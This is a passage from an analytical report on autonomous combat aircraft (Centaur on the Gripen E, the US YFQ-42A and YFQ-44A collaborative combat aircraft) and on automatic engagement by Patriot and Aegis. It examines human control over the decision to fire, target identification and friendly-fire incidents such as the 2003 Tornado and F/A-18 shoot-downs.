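Saab (2025) reports three flights, which Helsing dates to 28 May and 3 June 2025. A safety pilot in the Gripen E switched on the Centaur agent, which then controlled the aircraft's manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire when it calculated that the moment had come. This kept a person in the loop in the strict sense. The Reaper's satellite delay favours the same division of work, with software flying and a person deciding when to fire.

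Accounts of the Gripen E flights conflict. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports that the first two took place "via a simulator" and that in the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. Saab and Helsing both say that the Gripen handed control to Centaur. Breaking Defense, citing Saab, reports that in the third flight Centaur faced a real Gripen D, an older model with a human pilot. The first two may have been real flights against simulated opponents, which would explain the word "simulator" but not the disagreement about who was flying the aircraft. Saab and Helsing were in a better position to know, but they also had a commercial interest in promoting Centaur.

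Centaur used data from the Gripen's own sensors to track its opponent, while on the X-62A the other aircraft sent the agent its position and movements. Search points out that this amounted to fewer than 100 values, while real sensors can produce megabits of data every second. The Swedish team also varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and sometimes cut off data from command and control, according to ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025). Working without that outside data matters because an aircraft may lose its link. But three flights are a small sample, and Helsing gives no score against human pilots to support its claim of "human-level capabilities."

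### Sensors and the identity of the target

Each of these fights was against a single opponent that the testers had chosen in advance, so an agent that treated every aircraft as an enemy would have done as well as one that could recognise an airliner. The tests covered manoeuvring and aiming, and Centaur's also covered tracking, but none tested whether an agent could identify an unknown aircraft or judge whether attacking it would be lawful.

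Real sensors would make identification harder. Search describes radar warning receivers that report nonexistent threats, radars that give ambiguous readings of distance and speed, and infrared cameras that lose an aircraft against a sky of similar brightness. Two American programmes aim to bring agents closer to these conditions. VENOM, an Air Force project, set out to convert six ordinary F-16s into test aircraft whose agents would use data from the jets' own sensors. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme planned, as of May 2025, to study combat between several aircraft when agents have incomplete and uncertain information. The Air Force is also flying mission autonomy software on two uncrewed jets, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A.

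Better sensors alone would not move the decision to attack from a person to the agent. Moscioni quotes DARPA's plan for ACE, under which a person may choose the targets and weapons while the software handles the details of manoeuvre and tactics. A commander who also wanted the agent to choose targets would need results from a different kind of test. Testers would have to include airliners, friendly jets with broken radios and enemy aircraft flown to look harmless, and count how often the agent chose the wrong target.

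## Collaborative combat aircraft: the jets that now fire missiles

The dogfight tests did not require the software to tell an enemy from a bystander. That omission matters more now that two American jets carry missiles and have no safety pilot. General Atomics, which also makes the Reaper, builds the YFQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A Fury. Both are prototypes for the US Air Force's CCA programme. Each has fired an AIM-120, the radar-guided missile that American fighters use against aircraft too far away to see. The F in their names stands for fighter, Q for uncrewed and Y for prototype, so the production versions are the FQ-42A and FQ-44A.

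Neither jet is an autonomous UCAV, because a person still orders every shot. But both combine more of the features of an autonomous UCAV in one airframe than anything else the United States has shown publicly.

### What one airframe holds

The flight software keeps the jet stable, follows a course, and handles take-off and landing. FlightGlobal (2026) reports that both companies worked towards fully automated take-off and landing but scheduled it at different points in their test campaigns. On a Reaper, the launch crew near the war zone does much of that work.

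Very little is public about the sensors. General Atomics' press release *U.S. Air Force Awards GA-ASI Production Contract for FQ-42A CCA* (2026) describes a modular aircraft that can take different mission systems. The company traces the design to the XQ-67A, a jet it developed with the Air Force's research laboratory to carry sensors. The release does not list a radar or a camera.

If a jet has several sensors, its software has to combine their measurements into one track for each object, which engineers call sensor fusion. A common method gives each measurement a weight of 1/σ², where σ is its typical error, so that the more accurate sensor counts for more. If the errors are independent, the combined error is:

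σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Combining two estimates with errors of 300 and 400 metres reduces the error to 240 metres. But the formula assumes that both sensors are measuring the same object. If the radar is following an airliner and an infrared camera is following a fighter a few kilometres away, the software may merge them into a single track with a precise position where there is no aircraft. It could also attach the fighter's identity to the airliner. Fusion helps with aiming, but it helps with identification only if the software has matched the measurements correctly.

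Shield AI's Hivemind, one of the mission autonomy programs that choose the tactics, first flew on a Fury in February 2026. *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Hivemind handled changes to its mission in flight and showed some basic behaviours. Shield AI designed it to avoid moving obstacles and coordinate tactics with other aircraft. Anduril has its own program, Lattice.

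The Fury carries its missiles under its wings, while the Vengeance can also carry them in an internal bay, which makes the aircraft harder for radar to detect. FlightGlobal adds that the Air Force wants these first jets for air combat and expects later versions to add ground attack and electronic warfare. Hunting a missile launcher in a valley would therefore be a task for a later version.

The data link carries orders and target positions to the jet and sends the jet's position and condition back. Another link connects the jet to its missile. An AIM-120 receives the target's position before launch, flies towards a predicted interception point, and can take corrections by radio on the way. It switches on its own radar for the last part of the flight. A Reaper's sensor operator can steer a Hellfire away from a child until the moment of impact, but nobody can redirect an AIM-120 once it is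 homing by itself, so human control depends almost entirely on the decision before launch.

### One company's software in another company's jet

In February, Shield AI's Hivemind program flew on Anduril's aircraft. The Air Force made this possible by writing a common standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), and keeping ownership of it. The standard governs how mission software connects to the rest of the aircraft. For example, the mission software might send a command to turn east and descend to 20,000 feet, and the airframe maker's flight software would calculate how to move the control surfaces. Any mission software that follows the standard should be able to run on any jet that also follows it.

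The Air Force is opening the software to competition mainly for commercial reasons. If only Anduril could write software for the Fury, the company could set its own price. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that six companies may now compete for software licences over six years. Three of them, Anduril, Shield AI and RTX's Collins Aerospace, are competing in the first of two six-month rounds. The Air Force plans to choose one main supplier by summer 2027, and it will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives pilots a capability they can use.

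A single Fury running Hivemind meets neither of Maier's criteria for a system of systems, which are that the parts can work separately and that their owners do run them separately. Once a copy of Hivemind is on a Fury, the Air Force runs the program and the aircraft together, and the copy can do nothing useful without an aircraft. The case for calling the jet a system of systems is still stronger than for an aircraft from one manufacturer, because Shield AI develops Hivemind for its own purposes and had already flown it on an F-16 and on small jet target drones by 2024.

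The Air Force uses the term differently. In a statement in Aerotech News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025), it calls the CCA one component of a "Family of Systems" for air combat, a description that suits the wider group much better than the single jet.

Still, the architecture gives a single aircraft one of the problems of a true system of systems, because its parts now change on separate schedules. Two airframes and three mission programs make six combinations to test. If all six companies won licences, there would be twelve, not counting software versions. Shield AI expects the Air Force will be able to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force CCA drones fly in formation for first time*. At that pace, the X-62A's problem of software changing after a commander has set the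 limits could arise every day.

As the single owner, the Air Force can at least demand a test of each combination. The common standard could also help oversight. In principle, a safety monitor like the one on the X-62A could check commands passing from the mission software to the flight software, whichever company wrote the software. Engineers could then verify the monitor thoroughly and keep it unchanged while the tactics above it changed. Nothing the Air Force has published about the CCA shows that it has added such a monitor.

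### The missile shots over the Mojave

The Air Force prepared for the first missile launch in stages. In February 2026 it began flying a Fury with an inert AIM-120 to see how the aircraft handled. It then tested the data link between the jet and the missile, and checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands exactly. It announced the launch on 15 July in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), a release from DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service. The Fury had fired over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target", which existed only as data.

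In a statement published in 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120* (2026), Anduril vice-president Mark Shushnar said that the jet took off, Lattice received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and it fired. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) instead reports that the software sought out the target and locked on by itself. Shushnar's account seems more reliable, because Anduril would have had good reason to advertise that the jet had found its own target.

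An Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that the missile was inert (*Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). Its rocket motor evidently worked, so "inert" presumably means it had no explosive warhead.

The Vengeance followed in November, firing its AIM-120 from the internal bay. Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026) calls this a first for an aircraft of its kind. The target was again digital, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Earlier in the year, YFQ-42A flight tests had stopped for a month after one of the aircraft crashed in the Californian desert, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force : le drone Fury d'Anduril tire pour la première fois* (2026) reports.

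The two shots are good evidence that the software can relay an operator's order to a missile and that the missile leaves the jet safely. They provide almost no evidence about finding or identifying an aircraft, because the testers supplied the target. They also could not show whether the missile would have hit anything.

### Who decides, and for how long

In the July announcement, the Air Force promised that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". It said that a human operator keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times and alone decides whether to release a weapon. The same announcement also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, as saying that the jets can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

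Both statements can be true. An operator might pick one track, order an attack on it and set conditions such as a maximum firing range. The software would then fly the jet into position, prepare the missile and release it once those conditions were met. This arrangement would keep a person in the loop in the strict sense, and it matches Shushnar's account of the July test.

White's words could also cover a much broader arrangement, in which the pilot sets mission limits, such as an area, a type of aircraft and a period of 20 minutes, and the jet fires at anything that matches. The Air Force could still claim that the pilot had made the decision in advance, but nobody would have approved the particular shot.

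The difference depends on how many targets one order covers and how long the order stays valid. If an operator orders an attack on a single track and the jet needs three minutes to reach its firing position, the target could turn for home in that time, or an airliner could cross the line of fire. As long as the operator is still watching and can cancel, the approval reflects the current situation. But if the link fails and the jet carries on, it fires on a judgement that is three minutes old. The Air Force did not explain in the announcement what the aircraft would do in that case, and its promise of control "at all times" is hard to reconcile with a link that an enemy can jam.

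The promise is also a matter of policy, because anyone who can rewrite the software can remove the step that waits for an order. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 contains no general ban on autonomous weapon release, although New Atlas and La Nouvelle Tribune both write that American rules forbid it.

### One pilot and several jets

The pilot of a nearby fighter may eventually give orders to several CCA. Shield AI reported two steps towards this in autumn 2026. According to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*, the company's software carried out directives from the pilot of an airborne F-22, and within three weeks it also flew several CCA in formation while they practised tactics against distant aircraft. UA.News identifies the jet that worked with the F-22 as a Fury and describes the pilot's directives as high-level,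 meaning that the pilot gave the jet tasks but did not fly it.

*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 10 November that the formation flight had taken place on 26 October. Shield AI did not disclose how many aircraft took part or which models. The software had already flown two small jet target drones together in 2024, with all the computing on board. Brandon Tseng, the company's president, said then that the number "could have been 4, 8, 16, 32, and so on". The algorithms may be able to handle those numbers, but a pilot who has to approve every shot is much less likely to.

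Suppose a fighter pilot directs four CCA, each with two possible targets. The two sides fly towards each other at 500 mph each, so the gap closes by 447 metres a second. If the tracks become clear at 100 km and the pilot has to decide by 40 km, the pilot has 134 seconds for eight decisions, or about 17 seconds each, while also flying a fighter. That is enough time to read a label on a screen and press a button, but not to ask analysts for another look, as a Reaper crew can. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) links to an Air Force general's warning that pilots risk being overwhelmed by data when they control these aircraft.

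A Navy test in December 2025 shows one way to reduce that load. Two target drones flew off California under Hivemind's control, with a simulated F/A-18 as their leader. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* reports that the leader assigned them patrol positions to defend. When simulated enemy aircraft approached, the drones responded according to that task. People would control an autonomous UCAV in a similar way, by giving it a place and a job. But the drones were unarmed and the enemy was simulated, so a mistaken response could not have killed anyone.

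The Air Force has also been moving the CCA out of the test ranges. In July, airmen at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada refuelled Furies, loaded them with inert missiles and sent them up again (Military Embedded Systems, *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise*, 2026). By mid-September a Fury had flown alongside F-35s, but Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of teamwork (Newdick, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, 2026).

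The next step is Emerald Flag, a large exercise in Florida. On 3 December, Trevithick and Altman reported that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown there from Nevada, about 1,785 miles away. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit that develops ways to use the CCA, had said in September that the exercise would include the first live run of the whole chain, as part of an attack with crewed fighters. He wanted to learn whether the radios and the button he pushes to say "target" work. He also hoped that pilots would begin to trust the aircraft.

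No results were public when the jets arrived, and the Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would give only "limited details" afterwards. Outsiders will probably learn that the jets took part, but it would be more useful to know how often pilots corrected the software, how many targets they had to approve, and how long each approval took.

### Orders, numbers and price

The Air Force ordered both jets into production on 17 June 2026, four months early. It did not disclose the contracts' value or how many aircraft each company will build. It expects to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and wants at least 500 by 2032, with a long-term goal of about 1,000. Anduril says its production line can already deliver up to 150 a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*. If so, funding and testing are more likely than factory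 capacity to slow the programme.

For the 2027 financial year, the Air Force asked Congress for $996.5 million to buy CCA and $1.37 billion for research and development. These add up to Stassis's total of $2.37 billion, which seems to exclude a further $150 million for the following year's purchases. Congress may not provide all of it. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would cut the research money by nearly $137 million.

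There is no official price per aircraft. Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article for investors, reports an estimate by the trade publisher Shephard Media that the first 150 will cost about $4.5 billion. That is $30 million each, or about $59 million including development. Seven Reapers lost in 2025 cost more than $200 million, so on this estimate a CCA costs about as much as a Reaper and less than a crewed fighter.

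### Turkey, Australia and China

Two other countries had fired air-to-air missiles from uncrewed jets before the United States did, and they used real targets. In late November 2025, Turkey's Kızılelma shot down a target drone with a Turkish Gökdoğan missile. Baykar, the jet's maker, said the Kızılelma had tracked the target with its own radar. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone in Australia with an AIM-120 on 9 December. Boeing said that an F/A-18F flying with the MQ-28 shared sensor data with it, and that an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft gave permission to fire.

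These are stronger tests of the weapon than the American ones, because a real target moves through the air, returns a radar echo and shows whether the missile can hit. The Turkish shot is also better evidence that an aircraft can work alone, since by Baykar's account the jet did its own tracking. The Australian test is more informative about human control, because Boeing identified who authorised the shot and from where.

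The aircraft did not have to work out in either case whether the object ahead was an enemy, because the testers had put it there to be shot down. Digital targets could be better than real ones for testing that ability, because testers can insert a simulated airliner without endangering anyone and repeat the encounter hundreds of times. But simulated sensor data might be cleaner than real data, which would make the software look more reliable than it is.

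The MQ-28 has since gone further than its American counterparts in working with other forces. In June 2026 it joined American and allied aircraft in Valiant Shield, an exercise in the western Pacific, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Boeing's MQ-28 Integrates With US Air Force, Coalition Aircraft* (2026). The unit that develops tactics for the American CCA used the exercise to study how such an aircraft fits into a larger force.

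China has displayed several uncrewed jets but explained little about them. It showed the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, at a parade in Beijing in 2019, and in November 2025 its air force released video of one flying with a J-20 fighter. At another parade, in September 2025, it displayed several newer designs on lorries, including large tailless aircraft that foreign analysts took for uncrewed fighters. Analysts can learn something about an aircraft's stealth and size from its shape, but not how its software chooses tactics or whether a person would approve its shots. Confident claims about China's lead or lag in autonomy therefore deserve little weight.

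### One capable aircraft or many cheap ones

General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, says that air superiority now requires "affordable mass", meaning enough aircraft at a low enough price to accept losses. Taken further, this is an argument for spreading the work of one aircraft over many cheaper drones, linked by radio, with some carrying sensors and others missiles.

Suppose one capable aircraft has an 80 per cent chance of surviving long enough to do its job. The alternative is a group of four sensor drones and four armed drones, each with a 50 per cent chance of surviving. The group needs at least one drone of each kind to survive. The chance that at least one of four survives is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent, so the chance that the group can do the job is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 88 per cent. This is higher than the single aircraft's chance, even though the group would lose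 half its drones on average.

But the sensor drones also have to pass what they see to the armed ones. If jamming blocks that link 30 per cent of the time, the group's chance drops to about 62 per cent. To match the single aircraft, the link would have to work about 91 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that losses are independent, which they would not be if all eight drones ran the same faulty software. Even so, spreading the work across several drones protects against missiles but increases the dependence on radio, while a single aircraft that carries everything can keep working in radio silence.

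Limits are harder to enforce on a group. If a commander allows four shots, one aircraft can count them. But if four armed drones lose contact with each other, none can track how many shots the others have fired. The commander could allow each drone one shot in advance, but the group would lose the unused shot of any drone that was shot down. A recall order would also have to reach every drone. On the other hand, if something goes wrong, a cheap drone with one missile can do less damage by itself than a jet with several.

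The CCA sits between these options. It carries its own weapons and mission software but is meant to fly near a crewed fighter. Its link to that fighter is shorter than the Reaper's satellite connection and should be harder to jam, which gives a person a better chance of staying in the loop. At around $30 million, the aircraft is expensive to lose in large numbers, and Rogoway expects that the next batch may differ substantially in design and cost. If those aircraft are cheaper and more numerous, each pilot will have more shots to approve and will face more pressure to approve them in groups.

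### What has become of the Reaper crew's jobs

The table compares the jobs of a Reaper's crew and staff with what is publicly known about the American CCA. Flying is the most automated of these jobs, while identification and the decision to fire are the least automated and would need the most new work in an autonomous UCAV.

| Job on a Reaper | What software does on the CCA | What a person still does | What an autonomous UCAV would need |
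|---|---|---|---|
| Take off, fly and land | Flies the jet, including take-off and landing | Orders the mission and can redirect it | Safe behaviour without a link or GPS |
| Search for a target | Little is public; in July the software received a track | Chooses where to look | A search with its own sensors, tested against decoys and poor weather |
| Keep track of it | Takes in tracks and follows the one it is given | Watches for mistakes | Tracking that survives jamming and does not swap one aircraft for another |
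| Decide what it is | No public test | Judges whether the track is an enemy | Recognition software with a measured error rate, and a rule for unknown objects |
| Check the orders and the law | Can apply conditions that a pilot has set | Applies the rules of engagement and weighs civilian harm | Mission limits in a form that software can follow, and a rule for stopping |
| Choose manoeuvres | Chooses them within the assigned task | Sets the task | Tests of every software version against unfamiliar opponents |
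| Approve the shot | Waits for an order | Orders the engagement | Authority from a commander before launch, and software that selects targets within it |
| Fire and guide the weapon | Prepares and releases the missile, which then homes by itself | May be able to cancel before launch | A last check for bystanders just before release |
| Assess the result | No public test | Judges what the missile hit | Damage assessment on board, and a limit on repeat shots |
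| Question the order and explain it afterwards | Can record data, but cannot answer for the decision | Can refuse, and can answer an investigator | Records that show why it chose a target, and a named commander who answers for the mission |

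## Patriot and Aegis: defences that already engage by preset rules

In the American CCA tests, a person ordered each shot. Some air defences have been able to fire without such an order since the 1980s. They include Aegis, which protects US Navy warships, and Patriot, a mobile missile system that the US Army uses. Their crews choose settings beforehand, and the software can then fire at whatever matches them. Some of what has gone wrong with both systems is public.

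### How an Aegis crew writes its rules

Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers and weapons. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* describes it as automated from detection to kill, with a radar that can follow more than 100 targets at once. The software records each tracked object's position, speed and type (such as an aircraft or a cruise missile) and, if known, whether it is friendly.

The crew controls the automation through "doctrine", which *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) defines as a collection of rules for how a warship's combat system responds to sensor data. The word more often means an armed force's general teaching on how to fight. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for ship manuals, describes crews entering the rules by hand to adjust the automated reactions and choose among them.

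The Navy does not publish its working settings, but two invented rules show the logic:

1. If a track flies below 300 feet at more than 600 knots and sends no friendly reply, label it a hostile missile.
2. If a hostile missile is within 15 nautical miles and heading for the ship, engage it automatically.

The engagement rule launches the weapon, but it relies on the label that the identification rule has already attached. A friendly jet with a broken transponder, flying low and fast towards the ship, would match both rules. Bath explains that identification doctrine also depends on who the likely enemy is, what weapons it has, and how it would probably attack. If the crew's assumptions about the enemy are wrong, the software will apply the rules correctly and still pick the wrong target.

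Crews can also make Aegis wait for permission. In *Trust in the Machine*, a US Naval War College paper, Montgomery (2019) calls this standard practice in peacetime and criticises it through a fictional scene. In the scene, a destroyer near a Chinese-held reef is sailing with its launchers locked when missiles arrive at three times the speed of sound, and the crew responds too late to save the ship.

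The scene is invented, but the shortage of time is realistic. A radar 15 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 10 metres from about 29 km away. At three times the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in roughly 28 seconds. In that time, the crew must decide whether to fire, and their own missile must reach the incoming one.

Crews have also made fatal mistakes when the decision was theirs. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Some reported that it was descending, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* uses the case to illustrate decisions under stress. Because the captain authorised the shot, the case is better evidence about human judgement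 under pressure than about automatic fire.

More recently, on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, called it an apparent case of friendly fire. It did not attribute the shot to automatic engagement, so the incident is evidence only that ships with Aegis can still attack their own side's aircraft.

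### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked with Patriot and other Army air defences for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He complains that automatic mode is almost all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence one part of the engagement and leave the rest to the software.

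One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that operated briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when few friendly objects would be in the way and commanders would accept large risks. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly. Early studies that Hawley took part in found the logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

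That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to stop Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that fall towards their targets too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army became very confident in the system. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against that confidence, but the warning had no effect. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

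### The Tornado

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) recounts that a nearby Patriot crew, watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The symbol appeared because the Tornado's flight path matched criteria stored in the software. The battery had also sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply.

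The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

Central Command's investigators found no negligence. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), they concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement. The British inquiry explains how a crew could do that and still kill two allies:

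- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. They were broad enough to include a jet descending to land.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- Every coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery did not have those codes loaded.
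- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through another battery, and they lacked the wider picture of who was flying nearby.
- Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

The inquiry thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. It also criticised the routes for returning aircraft because planners had not taken the Patriot batteries into account. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the rules of engagement had not been robust enough.

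Most of these failures happened well before the minute in which the crew had to decide. Other people had set the criteria, the rules of engagement and the air routes in advance, and strategic-level oversight would depend on that work. A person did decide to launch, but had little information beyond the software's label.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Allied pilots quickly came to fear Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who reported that some pilots manoeuvred hard and made frantic calls to radar aircraft when a Patriot radar locked on to them. On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The battery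 did not fire, but the incident shows a further danger of automated weapons, because friendly forces may mistake them for the enemy and attack them.

Meanwhile, commanders had decided they wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley writes that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the software could still choose a target but could not fire at it.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command centre for the batteries accepted the track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the fighting, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), based on a Central Command summary, reports that this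 agreement made everyone involved more confident. Patriot then shot White down and killed him.

Accounts of the launch differ. The Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the centre's officer in charge ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. In his account, there was never an Iraqi missile; radar interference had created a false track, and when the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker, it found the F/A-18. His version is more detailed and, unlike the official summary, explains how radars could show a missile where there was only a jet.

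If Hawley is right, the new safeguard failed because of how two settings interacted. Standby prevented automatic fire only until someone took the batteries off standby, and the officer either didn't know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode. Agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same interference or software can mislead both at once.

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, no longer allowed them to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to wait for permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against them.

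### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight certain successes and one probable success. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that the batteries did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were going to land.

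Adding the Tornado and the F/A-18 makes 11 engagements, so 18 per cent of them hit friends. Such a high share doesn't require a high error rate, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, during the 30 days of the war. Let p be the chance that Patriot mistakes a friendly sortie for a missile and engages it, and assume that it also engages all nine real missiles. Then:

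share of engagements aimed at friends = 41,000p / (41,000p + 9)

| Chance of error per friendly sortie | Expected engagements of friends | Share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the 2003 result) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% |

A system that handled 99.9 per cent of friendly sorties correctly would therefore have fired at friendly aircraft more than four times as often as at the enemy. To keep friendly aircraft below 1 per cent of its targets, it could make no more than about one error in 450,000 friendly sorties.

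The calculation is rough. Two errors are too few to establish a reliable rate, since they are consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 errors per war. Many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several of the roughly 60 the coalition deployed. The Defense Science Board thought the batteries could have had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was probably far lower than one in 20,500.

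Routing friendly aircraft away from the batteries may be easier than improving software that is already right almost every time. The board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the encrypted IFF system, which had performed very poorly. If corridors had kept nine out of ten sorties away from the batteries, the 2003 error rate would have produced an average of 0.2 engagements of friendly aircraft, or about 2 per cent of all engagements.

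In the opposite situation, 200 missiles attack while only 100 friendly sorties are in the air. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the expected number of friendly aircraft engaged is 0.1, or 0.05 per cent of all engagements, compared with 82 per cent at the same error rate in the table. A senior commander who approves automatic fire therefore needs an estimate of the friendly and civilian traffic as well as the software's test results. The board made a similar criticism of Patriot in 2003, that its largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

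### Why supervisors stop paying attention

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of Patriot. Hawley, who studied the 2003 errors for the Army, doubts that people can do this reliably. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, an Army air-defence commander, asked how a crew could become alert at the right moment when the work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

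Operators get bored, and every day without a mistake gives them more reason to trust the software and less reason to check it. They also lose practice because they rarely run an engagement themselves. When something odd happens, they notice it later and take longer to work out who is flying where, which may use up the whole minute available. Simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are the hardest to rehearse.

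Hawley argues that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if someone could in theory stop it. American rules had long required "positive human control" of such defences, but in his experience officials thought "a warm body" at the console met that requirement.

After 2003 the Army increased oversight of engagement decisions and began teaching crews how to question the software's classifications. But by 2017 courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events didn't follow the script. This account comes mostly from one insider and is not backed by published error rates, but he had made the same criticisms 11 years before the Tornado was lost.

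Hawley still supports automatic fire against mass missile attacks, where crews who insist on checking everything could be overwhelmed. He wants crews to practise on hard cases so that they learn when to trust the software and when to doubt it. This training takes time and stable crews, which an air force that turned to autonomy because it was short of people might struggle to provide.

### What carries over to an aircraft

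Patriot and Aegis do a narrower job than an autonomous UCAV would. They protect a particular place or ship, mainly from objects flying fast towards it, and their crews can limit automatic fire to short periods when an attack is likely. A ballistic missile's path differs from that of nearly everything else in the sky, yet Patriot still reported one that did not exist. Speed and direction would do little to help a UCAV identify missile launchers on lorries, because they move much like other lorries.

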